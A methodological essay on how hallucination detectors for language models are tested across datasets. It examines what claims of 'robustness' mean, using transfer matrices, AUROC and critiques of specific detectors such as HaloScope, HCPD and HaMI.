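# When a hallucination detector can be called robust: dataset similarity and evidence of transfer

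## Hallucination detectors, their test datasets and the meanings of "robust"

A hallucination detector scores how likely a language model's answer is to be false or unsupported. Wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as right ones, so the text gives users little warning. With a reliable score, a system could hold back doubtful answers or fetch evidence before replying. Researchers have built many detectors and test most of them on public question-answering datasets. They often then call the detector robust, a word used for at least four different findings.

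### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination has no agreed definition. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites Venkit and colleagues' count of 31 frameworks, and itself counts every error a model makes as a hallucination, including biases and failures of common sense. Most work on detection uses a narrower definition. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as fluent output that is either factually wrong or inconsistent with the context the model received. Researchers normally judge factual error against a reference answer that comes with the dataset, and inconsistency against a passage given to the model. These two checks can disagree. For example, a model that accurately repeats an outdated passage gives an answer that is consistent with the passage but false.

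Labels usually come from an automatic procedure, which varies considerably between papers. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) counts an answer as truthful when BLEURT, a learned measure of how close two texts are in meaning, rates its similarity to the reference above 0.5. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4.1 to judge whether answer and reference agree, rechecks the class of answers on which GPT-4.1 errs most, and discards those where the verdict changes. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to sort answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, then drops the abstentions. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) samples ten answers to each question and searches them for the reference answer as a string of text. It trains only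 on questions where all ten answers match or none does, which excludes every question with mixed results. Two teams can therefore both report a result "on TriviaQA" but have graded their detectors against different labels, even without labelling errors.

### Three families of detector

Uncertainty and consistency scores use a model's uncertainty as a sign of possible hallucination. Perplexity, for instance, is computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Semantic entropy is computed by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping those that mean the same thing. It is higher when the answers are spread across more groups.

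A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. The probes here are trained to separate correct answers from hallucinated ones. SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023, is the probe that other researchers most often use as a baseline in the studies discussed here.

The remaining family of detectors uses a language model as a judge, either the model that wrote the answer or another one. The detector gives the judge the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The probability the judge assigns to "false" can serve as the hallucination score.

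For questions of transfer, the most important property of a detector is whether it needs fitting. Of the 16 detectors that Li and colleagues compare, nine need no fitting, and the seven that do all read the model's internals. A detector that needs no fitting, such as token confidence or semantic entropy, is called an untrained baseline and can be run directly on any dataset. It may still score better on one dataset than on another, but it has no training data for the test data to differ from. A probe is fitted to training data, so its behaviour on data from elsewhere has to be tested.

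### The datasets that recur

Datasets differ in knowledge scope and task format. Knowledge scope is the range of facts and subjects their questions draw on. Task format covers whether answers are free or multiple-choice, whether the dataset supplies a passage, and whether a question takes one reasoning step or several. Eight datasets come up repeatedly.

| Dataset | Knowledge scope | Usual task format |
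|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General trivia | Short free answer, no passage |
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Open-domain; real users' Google searches | Short free answer, with or without a passage |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia; crowdworkers wrote the questions | Answer is a stretch of a supplied passage; version 2 adds unanswerable questions |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | Free answer, often run without a passage |
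| TruthfulQA | Popular misconceptions | Short free answer, no passage |
| CoQA | Set by each passage, such as a film review | Conversational questions about a supplied passage |
| TyDiQA-GP (English part) | Set by each passage, such as a text on the Zhou dynasty | Reading comprehension with a supplied passage |
| RAGTruth | Set by the source documents | Answers and summaries written from supplied documents |

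The format column gives only the usual format because researchers change it freely. Niu and colleagues run SQuAD, TriviaQA, NQ and BioASQ without passages, which turns SQuAD from a reading test into a memory test. *HaluNet* (2025) uses NQ without passages in its main experiments and adds retrieved passages in a supplement. Du and colleagues list TruthfulQA among their "open-book" datasets, but their prompts for it contain no passage.

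*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) reports that two detectors did little better than guessing when moved between NQ and two other datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from more than one document). In that experiment, NQ came with a passage and the other two datasets did not. The paper notes that the comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of changing the dataset from the effect of changing the supplied context.

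### Scores and transfer

Nearly all of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score correct answers higher than hallucinated ones.

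AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all six scores were halved, AUROC would still be 0.89, but a system set to flag everything above 0.5 would no longer flag anything. A good AUROC on a new dataset therefore does not show whether an alarm threshold chosen on the old dataset still works.

To measure transfer, researchers fit a detector on one dataset, the source, and test it on another, the target. The detector's score on the target is its transfer score. An in-domain score comes from fitting and testing on separate parts of the same dataset. The transfer gap is the in-domain score minus the transfer score. It is easiest to interpret when both scores come from the target's test questions, because the difficulty of those questions then affects both scores.

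Researchers usually lay such results out as a matrix. In the arrangement that *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) uses for its six datasets, each row is a training dataset and each column a test dataset, so the diagonal holds the in-domain scores and every other cell is a transfer score. Here is an invented example with three datasets:

| Fitted on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
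| A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The gap for a detector trained on A and tested on B is the difference between two scores in column B. The in-domain score is 0.82 and the score from A is 0.80, so the gap is 0.02. The gap is 0.28 from A to C but 0.19 from C to A, and real matrices are asymmetric too. *HaluNet* prints its full matrix for this reason, noting that the best training source depends on the target and the language model. The mean gap over all six transfers in the example is 0.16, which describes neither the easy pair nor the hard ones.

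Niu and colleagues test on one dataset at a time and average the results of detectors trained separately on each of the other three. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) uses the same four datasets but pools TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ into one training set and tests only on BioASQ. The resulting numbers are not comparable, even if both are labelled "cross-dataset AUROC".

Terms and scores can also mislead, because papers define them differently. *Grounding Probes* (2026) fits probes on RAGTruth and tests them on HaluEval, a collection of question-answering, dialogue and summarisation examples. For summarisation, it reports a loss of 0.10 to 0.17 relative to the summarisation score on RAGTruth. This gap combines the effect of transfer with any difference in difficulty between the two datasets, and it can be negative. On question answering, the transferred probes beat the in-domain score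 for three of the four models whose hidden states they read. Cavus and colleagues use "gap" to mean the distance between an AUROC and the chance level of 0.5, so a larger gap is better in their tables. Orgad and colleagues subtract any transfer score below 0.5 from 1, to catch signals that reverse between datasets. A detector that ranks answers backwards and scores 0.3 therefore appears as 0.7 in their raw matrix, although anyone who deployed it unchanged would get 0.3.

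### Four findings under one word

Researchers sometimes call a detector robust because it gets good in-domain scores on several datasets, but these scores don't test transfer. Li and colleagues discuss robustness across task settings based on 17 datasets, each split into its own training, validation and test parts. A probe in such a benchmark is trained on labelled examples from every dataset on which it is tested. The results support the claim that the training method works repeatedly, provided somebody has labelled data of the new kind and refits the detector. This is useful to know, but it isn't evidence of how a detector performs on unfamiliar questions without refitting.

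A small transfer gap is a different finding. Du and colleagues speak of "robust transferability" partly because HaloScope, their detector trained on unlabelled answers, scores 0.763 on TruthfulQA with help from TriviaQA, against 0.786 with TruthfulQA alone. But a gap can also be small because the detector is poor to begin with. A detector that falls from 0.62 to 0.60 has a gap of 0.02 and is close to useless on both datasets. One that falls from 0.90 to 0.80 has a gap five times as large but is a much better choice on the target dataset.

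"Robust" can therefore also mean that a detector has a higher transfer score than rival methods. Showing this requires running the rivals on the same source-target pairs, with the same model, labels and test items. *When Answers Stray from Questions* claims robustness in both senses for its detector, which has the smallest gap and the highest score on BioASQ, more than 0.10 above SAPLMA for each of four language models. A method can have the smallest gap without having the highest score, so a study that reports only its own method's gap has not shown that the method outscores its rivals.

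Finally, robustness can mean stability when something other than the dataset changes, such as the length of the answers, the way the model samples them, or the model itself. Du and colleagues find that HaloScope scores 0.766 on TruthfulQA when the unlabelled answers it learns from are randomly sampled, and 0.786 when the model picks its most likely answer. Changing the model without refitting the detector is a far harsher test. *CHORD* (2026) reports a pilot study in which three fitted detectors, including SAPLMA, did well on the model that supplied their training data but dropped close to random guessing on two other models of about the same size. Refitting the detector for each new model, as Du and colleagues do when they move to larger ones, avoids that problem, but it tests whether the method works on the new model rather than whether a fitted detector transfers to it. Stability under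 a change of sampling or model is little evidence that a detector will work on new subject matter.

One paper may cover all four meanings of "robust". Niu and colleagues report that their detector, HaMI, performs strongly in-domain on four datasets, loses no more than 4.5% under transfer, scores 7% to 9% higher than SAPLMA after transfer, and remains steady as answers get longer.

The dispute is over when a hallucination detector can be called robust across data distributions. One view is that it is enough for the detector's own scores to hold up when it moves from one dataset to another. The other is that those scores mean little until rival detectors have gone through the same test. Under either view, it matters how different the datasets are, since moving between two datasets that cover much the same knowledge may be a weak test of robustness.

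## The view that a method's own transfer results are enough

If a detector's own transfer results are enough to call it robust, rival detectors don't need to be tested on the same transfer. HaloScope is a good case for judging this view, because Du and colleagues base their claim of "robust transferability" on HaloScope's own scores, and later statements of the claim omit its main qualification. In the 2024 paper, they concede that a drastic shift between the training answers and the test answers still has some effect on HaloScope. Their slides for that year's NeurIPS talk present the result under the heading "HaloScope can Generalize across Different Datasets", without the caveat. Du's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), describes the method as adaptable across language models and domains.

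### How HaloScope learns without labels

Training a probe normally requires answers labeled as correct or hallucinated. Du and colleagues wanted to use the unlabeled answers that a chat service accumulates anyway. Their method, HaloScope, uses the positions of the answers' embeddings to guess provisionally which ones are hallucinated, then trains an ordinary classifier on those guesses.

An embedding here is the vector of activations at one layer of the language model, read at the last token of the question and answer together. The procedure subtracts the average embedding from every embedding, which centres the cloud of answers on zero. It then stacks the embeddings into a matrix and computes the singular value decomposition. This standard operation finds the direction in which the answers spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on.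 Each direction v has a singular value σ that grows with the spread. HaloScope keeps the top k directions and gives an answer with centred embedding f this score:

ζ = (1/k) × [σ₁(f·v₁)² + σ₂(f·v₂)² + … + σₖ(f·vₖ)²]

Here f·v measures how far the answer lies from the centre along direction v. Suppose k is 2 and the singular values are 4 and 1. An answer that lies 3 units out along the first direction and 2 along the second scores (4×9 + 1×4)/2 = 20. An answer that lies 1 unit out along the first direction and 2 along the second scores (4×1 + 1×4)/2 = 4. With a threshold of 10, HaloScope would put the first answer in its hallucinated group and the second in its truthful group.

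Du and colleagues offer the intuition that distance from the centre can indicate hallucination if most answers are truthful. They reason that the average embedding then sits close to the truthful answers, while hallucinated answers lie further out and pull the top directions towards themselves. But the decomposition finds the directions of greatest spread, whatever causes it. Answers in another dataset might spread out mainly because of their subject or length, so it's worth testing whether the directions carry over.

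A two-layer neural network then learns to separate the two groups and gives each new answer a truthfulness score between 0 and 1. On all four datasets, the trained network detected hallucinations better than the geometric score alone. On TruthfulQA, with answers from LLaMA-2-7b-chat, it reached an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on true labels. HaloScope probably still needs some labels, because Du and colleagues choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold on 100 validation questions, and it is hard to see how they could compare settings without knowing which of those answers were correct.

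### What moves from TriviaQA to TruthfulQA

For the transfer test, Du and colleagues extracted the directions from TriviaQA answers and used them to score the unlabelled TruthfulQA answers. They split the TruthfulQA answers into two groups by score, trained the classifier on those groups, and tested it on held-out TruthfulQA questions. The AUROC was 0.763, which is 0.024 below the score with directions from TruthfulQA itself. A gap that small could be partly due to sampling error, since the test set had about 200 questions.

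| | In-domain test | Published transfer test | Frozen detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the directions | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TriviaQA |
| Answers that train the classifier | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
| Test answers | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA |
| AUROC | 0.786 | 0.763 | Not reported |

Only the scoring directions are transferred from TriviaQA. The classifier that judges the test answers is trained on several hundred TruthfulQA answers, so 0.763 is not a transfer score in the usual sense. A usual transfer score would come from a detector trained entirely on TriviaQA and tested on TruthfulQA without further training.

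A service that could repeat HaloScope's transfer procedure must already have unlabelled answers from the new domain. It could extract the directions from those answers instead, which is the in-domain version of HaloScope and scores slightly higher. It wouldn't need many, since Du and colleagues got 0.733 on TruthfulQA with only 100 unlabelled answers, so borrowing the directions from TriviaQA gains it very little. The test doesn't cover services that have no answers from the new domain yet, which are the ones that need transfer most. Du and colleagues come close to acknowledging this by naming as future work a classifier that generalises well when the unlabelled answers differ from the test answers.

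The test does suggest that the directions are not specific to one dataset. In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues kept the classifier but sorted the unlabelled TruthfulQA answers by other methods. Sorting by semantic entropy gave 0.660, and sorting by CCS*, a trained detector, gave 0.691. Training a classifier evidently can't make up for a poor sort, so the TriviaQA directions must have sorted the TruthfulQA answers fairly well to reach 0.763. This is an interesting finding about the geometry of a language model's activations, but it is narrower than a claim of "robust transferability".

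### Why the score on the target might be enough

Someone choosing a detector for a new domain wants to know how well it will work there. If its AUROC there is 0.76, other detectors' results don't change that. A developer who claims only that a detector keeps working in new domains can reasonably say that choosing between detectors is a separate matter.

Untrained baselines make the defence stronger. They have no source dataset, so their ordinary scores on the target are also their transfer scores. Du and colleagues ran eight such methods on the same TruthfulQA test questions, with the same model and labels. The best of them, semantic entropy, scored 0.622, and HaloScope with directions from TriviaQA scored 0.14 higher. The paper therefore already contains a direct comparison between HaloScope's transfer result and those eight methods.

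How much this argument is worth depends on the size of HaloScope's lead on the target, which varies enormously. These are the scores for answers from LLaMA-2-7b-chat:

| Target | HaloScope, in-domain | Best untrained baseline | HaloScope's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.786 | Semantic entropy, 0.622 | 0.16 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 0.940 | Perplexity, 0.785 | 0.16 |
| CoQA | 0.764 | Lexical similarity, 0.747 | 0.017 |
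| TriviaQA | 0.774 | Lexical similarity, 0.760 | 0.014 |

The only gap quoted in the text is 0.024, measured on TruthfulQA, where HaloScope could lose six times as much and still lead every untrained method. A loss of 0.024 would put it behind lexical similarity on both CoQA and TriviaQA. Lexical similarity is slower because it compares the wording of ten sampled answers, so some users would still prefer HaloScope at a slightly lower score.

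The argument from the user's needs has the same problem. A score of 0.76 is far better than any untrained method achieves on TruthfulQA, but on TyDiQA-GP it would be worse than the score of perplexity, which takes almost no computation. Users do care about the absolute score, but they can't tell whether it justifies training a detector until they know how well untrained methods score on the same dataset.

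The baseline also has to come from the same experiment. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports perplexity's scores on TriviaQA for answers from LLaMA-3.1-8b, labelled in three ways. Perplexity scored 0.806 with BLEURT labels, 0.855 with labels from ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording, and 0.538 with labels from the language model DeepSeek-V3. A developer who borrowed a baseline score from another paper could therefore make a weak detector look good. HaloScope's scores vary too. It scored 0.774 on TriviaQA in its original paper but 0.582 in Yang and colleagues' experiment, which used a different language model. Niu and colleagues also report lower scores for it.

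### Rivals that need training

Published target scores can't replace transfer scores for trained rivals, because these rivals do have a source dataset and changing it could change their scores. Du and colleagues compared HaloScope with two versions of one such method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), but did not run the transfer test on either. CCS trains a classifier without labels by requiring opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. The original version, which learns from human-written answers, scored 0.613 on TruthfulQA. CCS*, Du and colleagues' own version, learns from the same model-written answers as HaloScope and scored 0.680.

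A defender could reply that neither needed to, because detectors usually perform worse after transfer and HaloScope's 0.763 already exceeds what both versions of CCS achieve when they train on TruthfulQA itself. The reply is fairly persuasive in this case, but it depends on the in-domain score being an upper limit on the transfer score. TruthfulQA leaves only about 500 answers for training, while TriviaQA leaves more than 7,000, so a detector trained on TriviaQA might gain more from the extra data than it loses from the change of questions.

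The reply doesn't work for the classifier trained on true labels. Its in-domain score on TruthfulQA was 0.810, so it could lose nearly 0.05 in transfer and still match HaloScope. It is also the obvious rival to try. TriviaQA comes with reference answers that anyone can use to label a model's answers automatically, so the scarcity of labels that motivates HaloScope doesn't apply there. Du and colleagues used this classifier only as an upper bound on in-domain performance. A fair transfer test would give both detectors the same access to the target, either by freezing both after training on TriviaQA or by letting both learn from unlabelled TruthfulQA answers. The test would also have taken little compute, because four datasets make twelve source-target pairs and each pair needs only a small classifier trained on embeddings already extracted for the experiment.

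Du and colleagues plot transfer across all four datasets but discuss only transfer from TriviaQA to TruthfulQA. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, and the language model receives them with the same prompt. A good result between them is therefore weak evidence that HaloScope will work on questions about a supplied passage, such as those in CoQA and TyDiQA-GP.

### A detector that improves when it moves

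Yang and colleagues report that their own detector, HCPD, sometimes even scores higher after transfer than in-domain. HCPD is a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, trained to act as a judge. It uses only the question and the answer, so it can check text from a model whose internals are inaccessible. It lists criteria that suit the question, gives them weights that add up to one, scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion and takes the weighted sum. In one example, the question is which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics, and the answer given is Norway. HCPD put 60% of the weight on factual grounding, identified St. Moritz, Switzerland, as the location of the Games, and gave the answer a score of 1.

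Yang and colleagues train the judge by reinforcement learning. They turn each answer's BLEURT similarity to the reference into a target score from 1 to 10. The reward is 1 minus one-ninth of the distance between the judge's score and the target, so a score of 4 against a target of 7 earns 1 − 3/9, or 0.67. At test time they average five runs of the judge. On TriviaQA, with answers from LLaMA-3.1-8b, training raised the judge's performance from 0.665 to 0.863.

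Yang and colleagues then trained judges on each of four datasets (TriviaQA, NQ, CoQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions) and tested them on the others. With answers from LLaMA-3.1-8b, the judges kept high scores on every target except CoQA, where they had a modest drop that Yang and colleagues attribute to its conversational format. With answers from Qwen-3-8b, the judge trained on CoQA beat the in-domain judges on all three other datasets. They suggest that CoQA's passages provide richer supervision.

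The gap is negative on three targets, which would be enough to call HCPD robust if a method's own transfer results were sufficient. But Yang and colleagues ran these transfer tests only on HCPD, so it isn't clear whether the detector or the training data explains the result. CoQA may be a better training set than the other three, in which case SAPLMA might also have improved after training on it. The result would then be a reason to train on CoQA, whichever detector one prefers.

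HCPD is probably still ahead on those three targets. Its in-domain scores there are at least 0.06 above those of every rival, and the judge trained on CoQA scores even higher, so a rival would have to gain more than 0.06 from transfer to catch up. The indirect argument is much stronger here than for HaloScope, because HCPD also leads the rivals that learn from labels.

Yang and colleagues did test trained rivals on other kinds of transfer. They trained SAPLMA, HaloScope and another probe, TSV, on one language model's answers and tested them on answers from other models. HCPD scored higher in all but one of these comparisons. The exception was on NQ, where HCPD scored 0.601 and SAPLMA scored 0.689 when they were trained on answers from Qwen-3-8b and tested on answers from Qwen-2.5-14b.

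They also tested some of the rivals on a new dataset, and there HCPD's lead almost vanished. The detectors that need training were trained on TriviaQA, and all of them were then tested on passages in which a language model had continued Wikipedia articles. HCPD scored 0.744, HaloScope 0.717, CCS 0.702 and TSV 0.651. Perplexity, which needs no training, scored 0.742. The difference of 0.002 between HCPD and perplexity is well inside the reported margins of 0.014 and 0.021, so the paper's claim that HCPD "consistently outperforms existing baselines" is too strong for this test. The comparison also omits SAPLMA, which had the second-best average in the main in-domain results for both language models. SAPLMA might well have won, because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the Wikipedia passages, and when it labelled the TriviaQA answers, SAPLMA came within 0.005 of HCPD. Even without SAPLMA in the comparison,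 a user who wanted to check long passages of this kind would have had little reason to train a detector on TriviaQA when perplexity did just as well.

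## The view that robustness requires direct comparison

On the opposing view, a transfer score can't show that a detector is robust until rival detectors have gone through the same transfer test. A score of 0.80 on a new dataset may come from a detector that transfers well, or from a dataset on which almost any detector would reach 0.80. Some datasets are easy because the language model gives its wrong answers much lower probabilities than its right ones, so even a crude score can tell them apart. Rivals' results can help distinguish a good detector from an easy dataset, because all the detectors are tested on the same data and any difference beyond sampling error comes from the methods.

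### Two detectors and an untrained baseline

In a hypothetical comparison, researchers fit two detectors, A and B, on part of the target dataset. On the rest of it, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.78. When the researchers fit both detectors on a different source and use the same test questions, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.77. Token confidence, which needs no fitting, scores 0.81.

| Detector | In-domain score | Transfer score | Transfer gap |
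|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Token confidence | 0.81 | 0.81 | None |

A paper about B could accurately report that B loses only 0.01 under transfer, a tenth of what A loses, and a paper about A could accurately report that A still outscores B. Both papers would give the wrong impression if they left out the last row, because someone with no labelled answers from the target would do better to use token confidence and train nothing.

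A is still useful to a user who can label some target answers and refit it, because it would then beat token confidence by 0.09. But a claim of robustness is meant to cover users who have no labels from the target.

### Effective robustness in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers faced the same problem earlier. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. In an example much like the one above, they describe one model whose accuracy falls from 0.80 on the standard test images to 0.75 on new ones, and another whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.76. They prefer to call the first model more robust, even though the second still classifies slightly more of the new images correctly. Accuracy on the standard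 images is a confounder because a model that is better at classifying images in general will also do better on new ones, even if it has no special resistance to the change.

To remove the confounder, Taori and colleagues plotted the two accuracies of 78 ordinary models, meaning models without any technique intended to improve robustness, and fitted a line through them on rescaled axes. The line gives β(x), the accuracy to expect on the new images from a model with accuracy x on the standard ones. A model's effective robustness ρ is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

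ρ = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on standard images)

The line also takes care of the target's difficulty, since every model on it had to classify the same new images.

Suppose there were such a line for hallucination detectors, and that it predicted a transfer score of 0.79 for a detector with A's in-domain score and 0.71 for one with B's. A would have an effective robustness of 0.01 and B of 0.06. B would be more robust in this sense, but it would still be the worse detector to use. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the new images when a technique is added to a given model. They think a useful technique should improve both measures, and many don't. On a test with video frames, models trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points, but their relative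 robustness, for one common architecture, averaged −8.5 points. These models handled small changes between frames better than ordinary models with the same standard accuracy would. But the training had lowered their accuracy so much that, on average, they still classified fewer of the changed frames correctly than the same architecture without that training.

Most of the techniques in the study gave models little or no effective robustness to natural changes of dataset, including some that had looked successful because they raised accuracy on the new images. The main exception was training on much larger and more diverse data, which helped only some models.

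This measure is hard to use in hallucination research. A paper on a new detector rarely tests transfer for more than three or four methods, which is too few to fit a reliable line. Taori and colleagues also chose test sets whose labels people had checked, so that a perfect classifier should do equally well on the old and new images. Automatic labels on question-answering datasets don't provide that assurance. Researchers can still use other methods' scores on the target dataset to judge what an ordinary method would achieve there. A direct comparison does this with a handful of rival methods instead of a fitted line.

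### What remains after subtracting an untrained score

Orgad and colleagues changed their interpretation of their transfer matrix after comparing it with a single untrained baseline. They used four language models and ten datasets, which included trivia, film roles, mathematics, the sentiment of film reviews, whether one sentence follows from another, and which person or thing a word refers to. Their probe is a linear classifier that takes as input the activations at the "exact answer" tokens. In a sentence stating that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut, these would be the tokens of "Hartford".

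In-domain, the probe was excellent. The strongest baseline that used only the model's output was the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning it into a probability. For answers from Mistral-7b-instruct, the two compared as follows:

| Dataset | Probe, in-domain | Lowest logit, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.75 |
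| Winobias (word reference) | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Math | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. The transferred probes rarely beat the logit baseline on the target dataset, although most scored above 0.5. A transferred probe that scored 0.70 on TriviaQA, for example, would be far above chance but 0.05 below a baseline that needs no training. The raw scores looked like support for the idea that language models represent truth in one universal way, but most of the apparent success disappeared when Orgad and colleagues subtracted the baseline's score on each target. They conclude that past evidence for generalisation may have been overstated.

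After the subtraction, probes still transferred among datasets that require factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and film roles) and among those that require common-sense reasoning (Winobias, Winogrande and sentence inference). Orgad and colleagues infer that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness. Datasets that share a skill often share knowledge too, so this inference needs a separate test. It also doesn't explain why transfer between TriviaQA and Math was much better in one direction than in the other, and they have no other explanation.

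The evaluation favoured the probes in two ways. It counted a reversed ranking as a success, and it used the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset. The probes failed to beat the baseline even with this help, which makes the negative result more convincing. The claim that transferred probes rely on information already present in the logits is less secure, because two detectors can have the same AUROC while catching different hallucinations. A better test would be whether combining the probe with the logit score beats the logit score alone.

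### When transfer changes the ranking

An early study of transferred probes shows the risk of testing only a new method for transfer and ranking its trained rivals by their published in-domain scores. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares two probes that differ only in what they learn to predict. The accuracy probe predicts whether an answer is correct, and the semantic entropy probe predicts whether the model's answers to a question would vary in meaning.

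The semantic entropy probe is a logistic regression that predicts from a model's activations whether a question has high or low semantic entropy. For each training question, activations were recorded for one answer, and semantic entropy was calculated from ten more sampled answers. The questions were then divided into high and low entropy at the threshold that made each group as uniform as possible. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question. The method uses no reference answers, so the probe can learn from unlabelled questions.

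When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two probes performed about equally well. The average difference across datasets ranged from 0.020 in favour of the accuracy probe to 0.028 in favour of the semantic entropy probe, depending on the language model and the length of its answers. For Llama-2-7B, the accuracy probe was ahead at most layers on three of the four datasets. When the probes were tested on datasets they had not been trained on, the semantic entropy probe led in every setting, by 0.022 to 0.105 on average. For short answers from Llama-2-7B, its lead was 0.077. A researcher who compared the probes only in-domain would have had no reason to prefer the semantic entropy probe and might well have picked the accuracy probe.

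This comparison is well controlled because both probes use the same activations, classifier and questions, so the difference in transfer must come from the training labels. Kossen and colleagues suggest that an accuracy probe may learn to recognise subjects on which the model often errs, which helps little when those subjects are rare in the new dataset. Semantic entropy depends only on the model's own behaviour, and they found it easier than correctness to predict from activations. They did not test this possible explanation directly.

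The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because the paper describes the transfer test in two incompatible ways. The text describes training on one dataset and testing on the rest, while a figure caption describes training on all datasets but one and testing on that one. Training on pooled datasets could make transfer considerably easier.

They also ran the untrained methods. Semantic entropy itself, calculated from ten sampled answers, still beat the probe trained to predict it. The comparison therefore supports the claim of "robust" in the paper's full title only in the sense of robust compared with accuracy probes, for users who don't have the compute to generate ten extra answers to every question.

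### HaMI's lead and where it may come from

Niu and colleagues tested three competing detectors on the same transfer task as their own, HaMI, so their claim of robustness is much better supported than it would be by HaMI's scores alone. HaMI gives every token in an answer a hallucination score. Because the training labels apply only to whole answers, HaMI selects the highest-scoring tokens (two in an answer of ten tokens), and training raises their scores in hallucinated answers and lowers them in correct ones. This lets HaMI find the few words that make an answer wrong, wherever they occur.

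The test used TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ and BioASQ, with answers from LLaMA-3.1-8B. HaMI had the best transfer score on every target, 7% to 9% above SAPLMA, the strongest of the three other detectors. HaMI's largest drop from its in-domain score was 4.5%, on BioASQ. Niu and colleagues report in-domain results as relative percentages. If the 7% to 9% is also relative, HaMI's lead over SAPLMA is roughly 0.05 to 0.07.

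HaMI has an advantage that SAPLMA lacks, however. In its default form, it samples several answers to each test question and checks how many agree in meaning. It multiplies the activations by 1 plus the share that agree, so if three of six sampled answers agree, the multiplier is 1.5. That share needs no fitting and comes fresh from the target, which means that part of HaMI's input is itself an untrained baseline. Niu and colleagues also report in-domain scores for a version without it, called HaMI*:

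| Detector, in-domain on LLaMA-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ | BioASQ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaMI | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.820 | 0.836 | 0.845 |
| HaMI* | 0.854 | 0.783 | 0.788 | 0.823 | 0.812 |
| SAPLMA | 0.835 | 0.769 | 0.781 | 0.821 | 0.802 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.828 | 0.787 | 0.773 | 0.757 | 0.786 |

About three-quarters of HaMI's mean lead over SAPLMA comes from the agreement among sampled answers. The same may be true after transfer, since this agreement signal is untrained and so doesn't depend on a source dataset. Testing whether HaMI's way of choosing tokens transfers better would require transferring HaMI* as well, or giving SAPLMA the same multiplier.

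HaMI's lead over SAPLMA on BioASQ is less impressive than it appears, because SAPLMA, the best trained rival, did no better there than semantic entropy, which needs no training. Semantic entropy scores 0.757 on BioASQ. A drop of 4.5% leaves HaMI at about 0.79 or 0.80, so HaMI probably remains the better detector there. SAPLMA is at least 7% behind HaMI, so it must have fallen to about 0.75 or lower.

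Niu and colleagues average results over the three sources for each target, which adds another uncertainty. A mean of about 0.80 could come from sources that gave 0.86, 0.84 and 0.69, or from three sources that each gave 0.80. A user who has only the third dataset to train on would get 0.69 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

HaloScope's scores in the same paper show why a direct comparison may not settle how good the rival detector is. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, HaloScope scored between 0.61 and 0.67 in-domain on the four datasets. TriviaQA is the only dataset in both papers' main results. HaloScope scored 0.610 on it here, below perplexity (0.732) and CCS (0.675), whereas Du and colleagues had measured 0.774. But Du and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7b-chat, its most likely answers and BLEURT labels, while Niu and colleagues used a newer model, answers sampled with some randomness and labels from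 GPT-4.1. HaloScope may work poorly on newer models, it may depend on labels that measure similarity of wording, or the setup of the rerun may have suited it badly. Rerunning the original experiment alongside the new one would help to distinguish these explanations.

### A weak rival

A comparison can also mislead when the other detector is too easy to beat. *TDGNet* (Hemmat, Torr and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The detector treats the tokens as a network, links two tokens when one attends strongly to the other, and tracks how these links change from step to step. Hemmat and colleagues trained both TDGNet and CCS on each of four datasets in turn and tested them on the other three.

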